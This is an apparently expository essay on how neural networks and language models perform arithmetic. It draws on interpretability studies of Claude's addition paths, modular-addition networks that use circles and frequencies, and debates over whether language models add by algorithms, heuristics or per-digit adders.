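Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two methods on a single sum, 36 + 59. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLPs using "features", each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by suppressing some of them in Claude itself.

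One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums of about 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As the researchers describe them, neither path carries a 1.

The second path contains a small lookup table. A network needs an intermediate step of this kind because no neuron can detect that the sum is 5 directly from the two numbers. A neuron adds up a contribution from each number and responds only if the total is positive. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, added together, equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, added together, since both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the neuron responds to both of the sums that make 5, it must therefore also respond to at least one of the others, which make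 4 and 6.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Suppressing the size features disrupted the estimate but left the last digit intact. This is the two-way pattern of selective damage that is hard to find in patients, though the evidence comes from one sum and isn't entirely consistent. The answer 98 ends in 8, as it would if Claude had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91.

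Claude also used the table entry for 6 and 9 outside ordinary sums, to predict that volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded in 1960, came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. On (4 + 5) × 3, Claude used the sum as a step towards 27. The table therefore does fairly well on the tests of transfer and intermediate results, which a stored link from "36 + 59" to "95" would fail.

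When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described column addition, including the carried 1. The features active while it produced the answer belonged to the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

### When an estimate and a last digit are enough

A rough estimate can contribute to an exact answer because the last digit rules out nine numbers in ten. If the true sum is s, the candidates with the right last digit are s, s ± 10, s ± 20 and so on. An estimate with an error of e lies |e| away from s and at least 10 − |e| away from every other candidate. The true sum is therefore the closest candidate whenever

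|e| < 10 − |e|, or |e| < 5

The sum 36 + 59 must end in 5, so any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten isn't accurate enough, because 40 + 60 = 100 is halfway between 95 and 105.

Suppose the error grows in proportion to the sum, so that |e| = ps. The method then works only while

s < 5/p

With a 4% error, the limit is 125. At 100 the estimate is off by 4, which is safe. At 200 it is off by 8, so an estimate of 208 leads to 210 instead of 200. Sums of two two-digit numbers go up to 198, so covering them all would require an error below about 2.5%.

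With the last two digits instead of one, the candidates are a hundred apart and the limit rises tenfold, to 1,250 for a 4% error. But the tens digit depends on whether the ones digits carry, so the network must either handle carries or store a table of 10,000 entries.

Random errors would make the decline gradual. If the estimates scatter around the true sum in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2% of the sum, the method succeeds about 99% of the time when the sum is 100, 79% at 200 and 38% at 500. Wrong answers would have the right last digit and would usually be off by exactly ten, as happens when someone forgets to carry into the tens. A tester could still tell the two apart, because forgotten carries only make answers too low, and only on sums that need a carry, while bad estimates can make them too high or too low and become more common as sums get larger.

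There is some evidence that language models represent differences in size proportionally. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the internal states for numbers from 1 to 1,000 get closer together as the numbers grow, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. When comparing quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama-3-8B needed a difference of about 20%, a threshold similar to people's, but another model showed no such threshold. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model judged whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third number, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the ratio of the sum to the third number approached 1.

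Neither study measured the error of an estimate used in addition. An estimate with a 20% error would determine only sums below 25, and Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Cacioli's model, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, so any estimate it uses must be much more accurate. The limit of 5/p applies only to networks that add in this way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes models in which separate groups of neurons produce the hundreds, tens and units digits. Llama may get its last digits from Fourier features, which represent numbers as positions on a circle.

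### A network that counts when it is unsure

Claude's two paths run at the same time on the same sum, whereas the children in Siegler's studies usually tried to remember an answer and counted if they couldn't. Jeff Shrager, who developed that theory with Siegler, has since helped build a neural network that works more like the children. In *A Small Math Model*, Rahman and Shrager (2025) trained it to count and to add numbers from 1 to 5.

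The network gives each possible answer a probability, p. Its confidence depends on how spread out these probabilities are, which is measured by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 2 bits when four answers have a quarter each. When the network's confidence in a sum falls below a threshold, it counts on its "fingers" instead, using the counting it has learned so far, and then trains on the answer it gets.

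The network at first favoured several wrong answers to 3 + 4. It repeated one of the numbers (3 or 4), continued the sequence 3, 4 with 5, or miscounted and got 6 or 8. By the end of 50,000 training cycles, it gave 7 with a probability close to 1. Its use of finger-counting peaked, went through several smaller peaks, and then fell to zero as recall became nearly perfect. When Rahman and Shrager introduced addition before the network could count reliably, the two skills interfered with each other for a while.

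The network's accuracy improved as it stopped using its procedure. It had only 25 sums to learn, so it could easily store a complete table of answers, and accuracy alone would not have shown the change. Rahman and Shrager also built the threshold and the finger-counting into the network themselves. Their model shows that a network can learn well with this arrangement, but not that ordinary training would produce the arrangement.

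### Exact answers where an estimate would do

People often switch to estimation to save effort. To test whether language models do too, *StreetMath* (Tseng, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gave five small open models 1,000 everyday problems about shopping totals, discounts, taxes, unit prices and tips. The prompts asked roughly how much something would cost. The four options for each problem were the exact answer, one within 20% of it, and two much further off. Only the close approximation counted as correct.

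The models mostly worked out the exact answer, and when they gave an approximate one, they had usually calculated first and then rounded. Dream-7B chose the exact answer all 1,000 times. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length used an average of 228 tokens per problem, compared with 125 for the ordinary version. So these models didn't use estimation to save work, although choosing an exact answer when one is offered isn't an arithmetic error.

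Tseng and colleagues also removed weights that seemed important for exact arithmetic. Even slight pruning reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, almost to zero, while most models' *StreetMath* scores held steady or rose. They conclude that exact and approximate arithmetic rely on largely separate parts of the models. This is doubtful because choosing at random would get about 250 of the 1,000 *StreetMath* problems right, while guessing earns no comparable credit on GSM8K. The models Dream-7B and Mamba-GPT-3B started at 0 and 174 on *StreetMath*, so damage that made their answers random would have raised their scores.

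### Written steps as a backup

Rahman and Shrager compare their network's finger-counting to language models' use of tools and written reasoning. Written reasoning can serve as a backup only if it contributes to the answer.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small transformers trained only on arithmetic. A one-layer network got none of its five-digit multiplications right. Having it write out the partial products raised its accuracy to 80.2%, and adding layers instead raised it to 79.1%. Having it write the answer from the last digit to the first, as people do on paper, made no difference by itself but raised accuracy to 99.6% when combined with the partial products. With all three changes, the network got every answer right.

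Reversing the answer lowered scores on division, which people work out from the first digit. The deeper network's score fell from 65.1% to 30.1%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners. A simpler explanation is that any system that produces one digit at a time does better when it already has the information the next digit depends on. The researchers chose the strategies themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would adopt them when it needed to.

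The strategies also overlap with remembering. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small model on written solutions that follow GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right. To add 27 and 64, a pupil writes 2 + 6 = 8, then works out 7 + 4 = 11, raises the 8 to 9 and writes 1 after it to get 91. The model learned the order of the steps first, but it got many of the small sums inside them wrong, and fewer than 10% of its final answers were right. As it learned to produce those sums directly, its accuracy rose to about 60%, and it eventually passed 80% on problems left out of training.

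Blocking the model's attention to the earlier steps that a calculation depended on did more harm than blocking irrelevant ones. Its written steps therefore contributed to its answers, unlike many of those that Barman and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B. Recall made this model's procedure reliable, whereas in the Small Math Model it replaced the procedure. This model both remembers and computes, so classifying it as doing only one would leave out much of what it does.

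### Whether networks switch when they need to

A backup method is of little use unless the network switches to it at the right times. The closest match to a child's confidence criterion comes from a study of factual questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. A model's confidence the first time predicted whether it would decline the second time, as if it were applying a threshold. In Gemma 3 27B, raising the internal activity associated with confidence made the model decline less often, and lowering that activity had the opposite effect. But declining is easier than switching methods, because it doesn't require a second method that works.

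Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran a more direct test with 4,000 arithmetic problems and a calculator. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. Between 26.5% and 54.0% of the models' decisions failed to match their needs. The counts behind those figures show how often each model used the calculator:

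| Model | When it needed the calculator | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% |

Three of the models were nearly twice as likely to use the calculator when they needed it, so their choices had some connection to their abilities, though a weak one. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B would have had fewer mismatches if it had never used the calculator. This comparison slightly overstates the problem with Qwen3-8B, because its mismatches were mostly unnecessary calls, which only waste some effort. The perfectionists among the adults did much the same when they worked out sums they could remember. The Llama models' more common mistake was to answer without help on problems they couldn't reliably solve.

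Cheng and colleagues could often tell from a model's internal activity whether it needed the calculator. They traced most of the mismatches to the step between this information and the decision to act, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". "Knowing" may be too strong a word, since a probe could succeed by detecting features that make problems harder, such as long numbers or multiplication signs, without finding any representation of the model's own limits.

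A newer model, GPT-5.5, had similar trouble. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that it often failed to use a calculator on word problems where one would have helped, and sometimes used one after indicating that it didn't need to. Besides choosing a backup at the right time, a model has to use it correctly. On the same problems, a Llama 3.2 model corrected 10 answers by using the calculator but got 219 wrong that it had answered correctly without one.

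Engineers can also add the switch from outside the model. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues had models answer directly first and write out their reasoning only if confidence in that answer fell below a threshold. This is nearly the rule in Siegler and Shrager's 1984 model. The method could cut the use of written reasoning by 25–30% without losing accuracy. However, no measure of confidence worked well for every model and task, and on GSM8K direct answers were so often wrong that little written reasoning could be skipped.

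Networks show even less sign of switching between methods within a single forward pass. When Lindsey and colleagues disrupted the last-digit path in Claude, the model confidently gave the wrong answer, 98. Claude was not trained to handle that kind of damage, so it may handle ordinary uncertainty better. On present evidence, though, networks have several methods, as children do, but seem to choose between them less well.

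### What a claim about degrees rules out

An obvious objection to this view is that it counts everything as computing to some degree. A lookup table would compute a little and a rock perhaps a very little, so no experiment could show that a network doesn't compute.

The objection would succeed if people said only that a network computes something "to some degree", but they can also make claims that could be wrong, such as that a network uses a particular procedure on a particular set of inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) show how to test such a claim in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They then used interchange interventions to test several descriptions of its internal state at each layer, for example that it had added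 the first two numbers but not yet the third.

The three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and the model had added them all by layer 11. Between those layers, no single description of a partial sum fitted every input. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the description vary by problem, so the model could be described as adding the first two numbers in one problem and keeping them separate in another. They gave any problem that fitted none of these descriptions a default description with no intermediate steps.

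The result gets two scores, faithfulness and strength. Faithfulness is the proportion of swaps that change the answer as predicted. Strength is the proportion of inputs that get a description with intermediate steps. The default description is always faithful but has no strength, because it includes only the problem and the model's answer. Claiming intermediate steps for more inputs adds strength but creates more ways to be wrong. For example, the claim that a network uses a carry in 90% of the sums that need one is false if swapping the carry has the predicted effect on only half of those sums.

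A complete table of sums gets a strength of zero by this standard, provided that researchers restrict how flexible their maps can be. There is no agreed strength at which a network starts to count as computing, but some cases are still clear, just as someone who knows ten words of French is clearly not fluent. The Small Math Model would presumably have scored well for counting when it relied most on finger-counting. By the end of training, when nearly all its answers were right, it would have scored zero.

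## Whether approximate parts can carry out an exact method

Claude's estimate of "about 92" was off by three, but combining it with the last digit gave exactly 95. The error in each part is hard to measure in a large model, and much easier to measure in a small network trained on a single task. Of these tasks, researchers best understand modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number p, and giving the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

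### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the test pairs right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorized sums can't explain this, because the training data didn't include the answers to the test pairs.

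Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, so that the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are neighbours on the circle, and with k = 14 each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

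cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of a + b on the circle. A total above 112 simply goes past the starting point, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

and picks the candidate with the highest score. The score is 1 when c is the right remainder and lower for every other candidate. For 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, the scores are:

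| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The answer is 2, which is ahead of its neighbours by 0.38. This lead is called the margin. With p = 113 the positions are much closer together, and the margin shrinks to 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Changing k doesn't widen the margin, because it only changes which candidates come second. With k = 14, for instance, they are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer.

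The network solves this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. They all give the right answer a score of 1, but they disagree about the rivals. The number 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the margins are:

| Frequencies | Right answer | Closest rival | Margin |
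|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 14 and 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35 and 52 | 3 | 2.466 | 0.53 |
| All five | 5 | 2.590 | 2.41 |

Five frequencies together have a margin about 1,600 times that of one.

### What the network does without

The real network follows these formulas only roughly. In the identity for cos(w(a + b)), the two products should have equal weight, but for frequency 14 their weights in the network were 44.6 and 43.6. The ideal formula explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in each of the network's ten sine and cosine signals. Most of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, but 79 didn't fit this pattern well.

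To check that the network used the method, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, a penalty that is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answers. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 candidates the same probability. When they instead removed everything except the five frequencies from the final scores, the loss fell by 70%, so whatever the network computed outside the method was making its answers slightly worse.

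They also tracked the network's shift from memorizing answers to calculating them during training. It memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes, then built up the circular method over the next 8,000, while its answers to new pairs were still mostly wrong. Its test scores jumped only when it lost the memorized answers. Siegler's children went the other way, from counting to remembering. The network's training favored the method because it penalized large weights, and the method needed less weight than the memorized answers did. Without some such penalty, the networks' test scores didn't jump.

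Networks that do other tasks use the same idea. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in a network that adds numbers shown as images, and language models also seem to place numbers on circles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. For example, 3⁵ leaves 5 and 3⁴ leaves 4. To multiply 5 by 4, the method adds the exponents to get 9, which lands on 3 on a circle of six positions, and 3³ = 27 leaves 6. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks used some less interpretable method for multiplication, but they had looked for circles with the numbers in their usual order, where this method shows no clear pattern.

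### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's method the Clock and argued that some networks use a different one. They trained two kinds of transformer with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other, as the trigonometric identities require. The other had fixed attention, which can only add the two numbers' positions.

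Adding two positions and halving the result gives the point midway between them, inside the circle. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza. Its score for a candidate c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

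The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, so some sums are harder than others. With p = 7 and k = 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 leave a remainder of 2. For 5 + 4, the first factor is 0.90 and the margin is 0.34. But 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet. The first factor drops to 0.22 and the margin to 0.08. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a single circle isn't enough to distinguish their sums.

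We can use this weakness to predict which sums the network should get wrong if it is damaged. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference when it had only one. By the error-pattern test, this is good evidence that the two networks use different methods.

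In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and Pizza methods are really different. They studied hundreds of trained networks, as well as one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both of the published networks, the signals entering the neurons formed the same filled disc of midpoints. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes Nanda's network as a Clock.

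McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed one description that covers both. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. A prime like 113 can't be factored this way, but each frequency still gives a group of candidates higher scores, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

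This is like ruling out wrong answers to 27 + 64 by their size and last digit, but McCracken and colleagues also prove how many clues are enough. For p = 113, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by more than 0.6. For p of about a million, thirteen frequencies give at least the same chance of a margin above 1.3.

The disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of a method should include. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of points in the same order but store their lists differently. At that level of detail, they are one algorithm. But a description must include the extra factor in the Pizza's score to show which sums have the smallest margins. Some networks may also use methods that neither side has explained, since only about a third of the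 one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

A Pizza network still has to double an angle to get from the midpoint to the answer, because the midpoint gives w(a + b)/2 and the scores depend on w(a + b). Neurons that turn negative totals into zero can't do this exactly. One simple substitute is |cos t| − |sin t|, which approximates cos 2t with an error of up to 0.17.

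Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the networks do something more accurate. Each neuron has its own offset, φ, which shifts the angle it responds to. It takes the cosine of the shifted angle, replaces negative values with zero, and adds the result to each candidate's score with a weight that depends on twice the offset. If there were infinitely many neurons, with offsets spread evenly around the circle, their total would be

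∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where the integral runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the Clock's score times a constant. A real network has only a limited number of neurons, so it adds up a limited number of terms, in the same way that students estimate the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, with p = 59 and 512 neurons, the offsets were roughly evenly spread and the output weights used almost exactly twice the offset. The finite sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The researchers trained 151 networks in all, and in the 100 whose neurons had the clearest frequencies, all the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

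They also found how the network makes up for the Pizza's weakness. Most neurons also respond slightly at double their main frequency. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, the main signal is weakest, and this small extra signal favours the right answer. As a result, the network's final scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (98% of the variation against 86%), even though its main calculation uses the midpoint. So we can't tell from the final scores alone which of the two methods a network uses.

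### Errors smaller than the margin

None of these parts is exact, but the network Yip and colleagues studied gets all 3,481 possible sums right. The reason is that the network's answer is whichever candidate scores highest, and small errors in the scores don't change the winner. If no score is off by more than ε, the right answer can lose at most ε and a rival can gain at most ε. The right answer therefore still wins if

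2ε < margin

In the example of 5 + 4 with p = 7, every score could be off by 0.18 and the answer would still be 2. With p = 113 and a single frequency, errors of 0.001 could change the answer. If all five frequencies count equally, each total could be off by 1.2 without changing the answer.

Yip and colleagues' network used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If these counted equally and followed the Clock formula, the right answer would score 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 1.89. Errors of the size they measured would move each score by about 0.1, far too little to change the answer. But when they bounded the errors from the weights alone, without running the network on every input, they could only guarantee limits of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Errors that large could move each score by about 1.4, enough to change the answer. The proof therefore shows that the neurons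 roughly compute the integral, but confirming that the answers are right requires testing every pair of inputs.

Someone could reasonably say that such a network only approximates, because it has no exact result before the final choice and its scores measure how well each candidate fits. A person could also get 91 by laying a 27 cm stick and a 64 cm stick end to end, measuring the total length and rounding to the nearest centimetre, and we might not want to call that arithmetic.

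The same objection would apply to a pocket calculator. Its circuits represent 0 and 1 as low and high voltages, and real voltages are never exact. In the 5-volt logic chips that became standard in the 1960s and 1970s, a gate sends out less than 0.4 volts for a 0 and more than 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate accepts anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2.0 volts as a 1, then sends out a clean voltage. Each gate therefore removes noise of up to 0.4 volts, and the circuit can compute exactly even though its parts, like those of every electronic device, are inexact.

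So a network with approximate parts can still carry out an exact method, provided that the steps would give the right answer if the parts were perfect and that the real errors stay within the margin. The circular method meets both conditions. With exact cosines, it is correct for every pair and every p, unlike rounding to the nearest ten. The ablations are also strong evidence that the network's internal steps match this algorithm, which is the test under the second view of computing.

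The comparison with circuits is imperfect because a circuit corrects small errors in its signals at every gate, which keeps them from building up over millions of steps. The modular network does this only once, when it picks the highest score, so errors from all its earlier parts are combined by then. Wei's binary adder is closer to a digital circuit because it snaps each cell to an allowed state after every update. A language model that writes out its working is also closer, because choosing a token discards small differences in the underlying scores. But if it chooses a wrong token, the later steps start from that mistake.

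Engineers also have to accept some chance of error. *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (2026) calculates error probabilities for circuits built from unreliable parts and looks for the setting that makes errors least likely. A trained network with fixed weights is easier to check because it makes the same errors every time, apart from tiny differences in rounding, so one complete test is enough.

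### From one circle to numbers of any size

A complete test is possible only because p is fixed. The network has one learned position for each number from 0 to p − 1 and none for p itself. These positions form a small lookup table for the numbers, though not for their sums. A network with p = 199 could do ordinary addition on any two numbers up to 99, since their total is at most 198 and never wraps around. To do the same with twenty-digit numbers, it would need more than 10²⁰ positions. On the strictest view, then, the network computes only addition modulo 113, not addition in general.

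In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) studied adding more numbers rather than larger ones. They trained networks to find the remainder when a sum of many numbers, each below p, is divided by p, and compared ordinary neurons with neurons that take the sine of their total. They proved that two sine neurons are enough for sums of any length, if each can add a constant to its total. The two neurons can give the sine and cosine of the total angle however many times it has gone round the circle, and the margin stays the same as more numbers are added.

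The ordinary neurons in their main comparison had no such constant, which makes the task impossible for them. Without the constant, multiplying all the inputs by the same amount multiplies all the scores by that amount, so the same answer still has the highest score. The input records only how many times each number occurs, so the network must give the same answer to 1 + 1 as to 1 + 1 + 1. Huang and Li trained both kinds of network on sums of 2 to 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks remained almost perfect, while the ordinary ones fell to chance accuracy. Both kinds can be trained on the same examples, so we can predict this difference on long sums from the mechanism but not from the task alone.

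To add larger numbers, a network needs something like columns. A circle of ten positions loses the carry, because it gives 1 for both 7 + 4 and 1 + 0. A circle of twenty positions keeps it, because two digits and a carry never add up to more than 19. There are only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. If a network got all 200 right, and something reliably moved it from column to column and passed on the carry, it could add numbers of any length using approximate parts.

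*Sketchpad* (2026) makes this kind of argument for a small model that works from images. It proves that if the margin is positive for every view the model can reach, calculations of any length are exact. The proof assumes the model's internal arithmetic is perfect, but real computers round numbers, so the margin must also be larger than the rounding errors.

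## Whether language models add by an algorithm or by heuristics

Unlike the small modular networks, language models can't be tested on every sum they might be given, so since 2024 several groups have examined their internals to find out how they add. The groups often studied the same models, but their descriptions seem to contradict each other. One group describes a collection of unrelated rules of thumb, another describes a method that adds angles, and a third describes a separate adder for each digit.

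### Thousands of small detectors

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-6.9B, two sizes of Llama 3, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They used problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token, so each model had to produce the whole answer in a single forward pass.

Nikankin and colleagues swapped activity between problems to find which parts of the model affected its answers. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and a probe could read the answer there from layer 16 of 32. About 200 MLP neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to keep doing arithmetic. The researchers plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron responded when the result of a subtraction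 was between 150 and 180, and then made answers in that range more likely. Another responded when either number in a sum left a remainder of 2 after division by 5.

The researchers listed patterns of this kind, such as ranges, remainders and digits in particular places, and gave a neuron a label if at least 60% of the problems it responded to most strongly fitted the pattern. They were able to label 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. This figure is less impressive because they drew up the list by looking at neurons, the list covers many ranges and eleven divisors, and a neuron can have several labels.

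Ablations gave better evidence. Removing all the neurons with a given label lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and usually lowered it less on other problems. Removing the neurons whose labels matched a particular problem also reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with other labels. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorized answers. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the right answer ends up with the highest total.

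The detectors also seem to develop gradually. In Pythia, the neurons in the final set already accounted for most of the heuristics' effect at the earliest stage of training when the model did arithmetic well. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier method. The modular addition network, by contrast, memorized its training sums before it learned to calculate.

### Shortcuts from a few digits

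Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the models' answers alone. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 multiplications of numbers with three to five digits. The models soon got the first and last digits of the answers right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits was as low as about 10%.

Deng and colleagues explain this by how many digits of the problem a model needs to work out each digit of the answer. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on the 7 and the 8, since 7 × 8 = 56 ends in 6. The first digit depends mostly on the leading digits, but the middle ones depend on nearly everything. They measured how often a rule that uses only a few digits of the problem gives the right answer digit, and found the same U shape as in the models' accuracy. They argue that the models learn the simplest rules first and use more digits only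 when necessary.

This is good evidence about the order in which the models learn, but weaker evidence that they never learn a procedure. A careless person doing long multiplication would also make most of their mistakes in the middle digits. When someone multiplies two five-digit numbers, the last column contains one product and the middle column contains five, and each product is a chance to make a mistake.

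A shortcut for addition is only a small step from a complete rule. Someone who looks only at the tens digits of two two-digit numbers gets the tens digit of the answer right 55% of the time, because the ones digits don't carry in 55% of cases. If they also look at the ones digits, they have enough information to be right every time. They might look up the answer in a large table or work it out with a carry, and their accuracy alone wouldn't show which.

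Deng and colleagues' tests on addition leave the same doubt. They trained the models on altered sums, such as a + b + 15, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 points. Asking only for the last digit of the sum raised accuracy by 26.1 points in Gemma and 13.7 in Llama. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends on how varied the answers are. But a network that adds by angles could also learn a + b + 15 easily, because adding a constant rotates every answer by the same amount. Nearly any method also makes fewer mistakes when it has fewer digits to produce.

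### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found something much more orderly. Their models represent a number a roughly as

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a grid of weights fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine together place the number on a circle, as in the modular addition networks. The plain a at the start stretches the circles into a helix, like a spiral staircase. On the circle with period 10, 17 and 27 are at the same angle, but on the staircase they are one turn apart.

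Subhash Kantamneni's post, also titled *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, explains how GPT-J uses the helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the model's real activity for a number with the nine-term formula, the model added almost as well. Removing the helix hurt the model's addition about as much as removing all of the activity that represented the number at the same layer.

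So the model has helices for the two numbers before the middle layers and one for their sum afterwards. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that neurons in the middle layers use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, as in the Clock, but they couldn't isolate that step. The formula also fitted Llama much less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama combines several methods, perhaps because its neurons are of a different type.

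GPT-J and Pythia are also two of the four models in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics, so the algorithm and the heuristics can both be correct descriptions only if they partly describe the same thing.

### One adder for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic*, which is about ordinary sums despite its title, divides the work by digit column instead. It tested Llama 3, in two sizes, and OLMo 2 7B on three-digit sums without carries, and measured how well each neuron's activity distinguished the possible sums in the ones, tens and hundreds columns. It then replaced the activity of one column's neurons at a time with their activity from a different sum. Llama-3-8B normally answers 578 to 347 + 231. With the ones-column activity from 261 + 512, which makes 773, it should answer 573.

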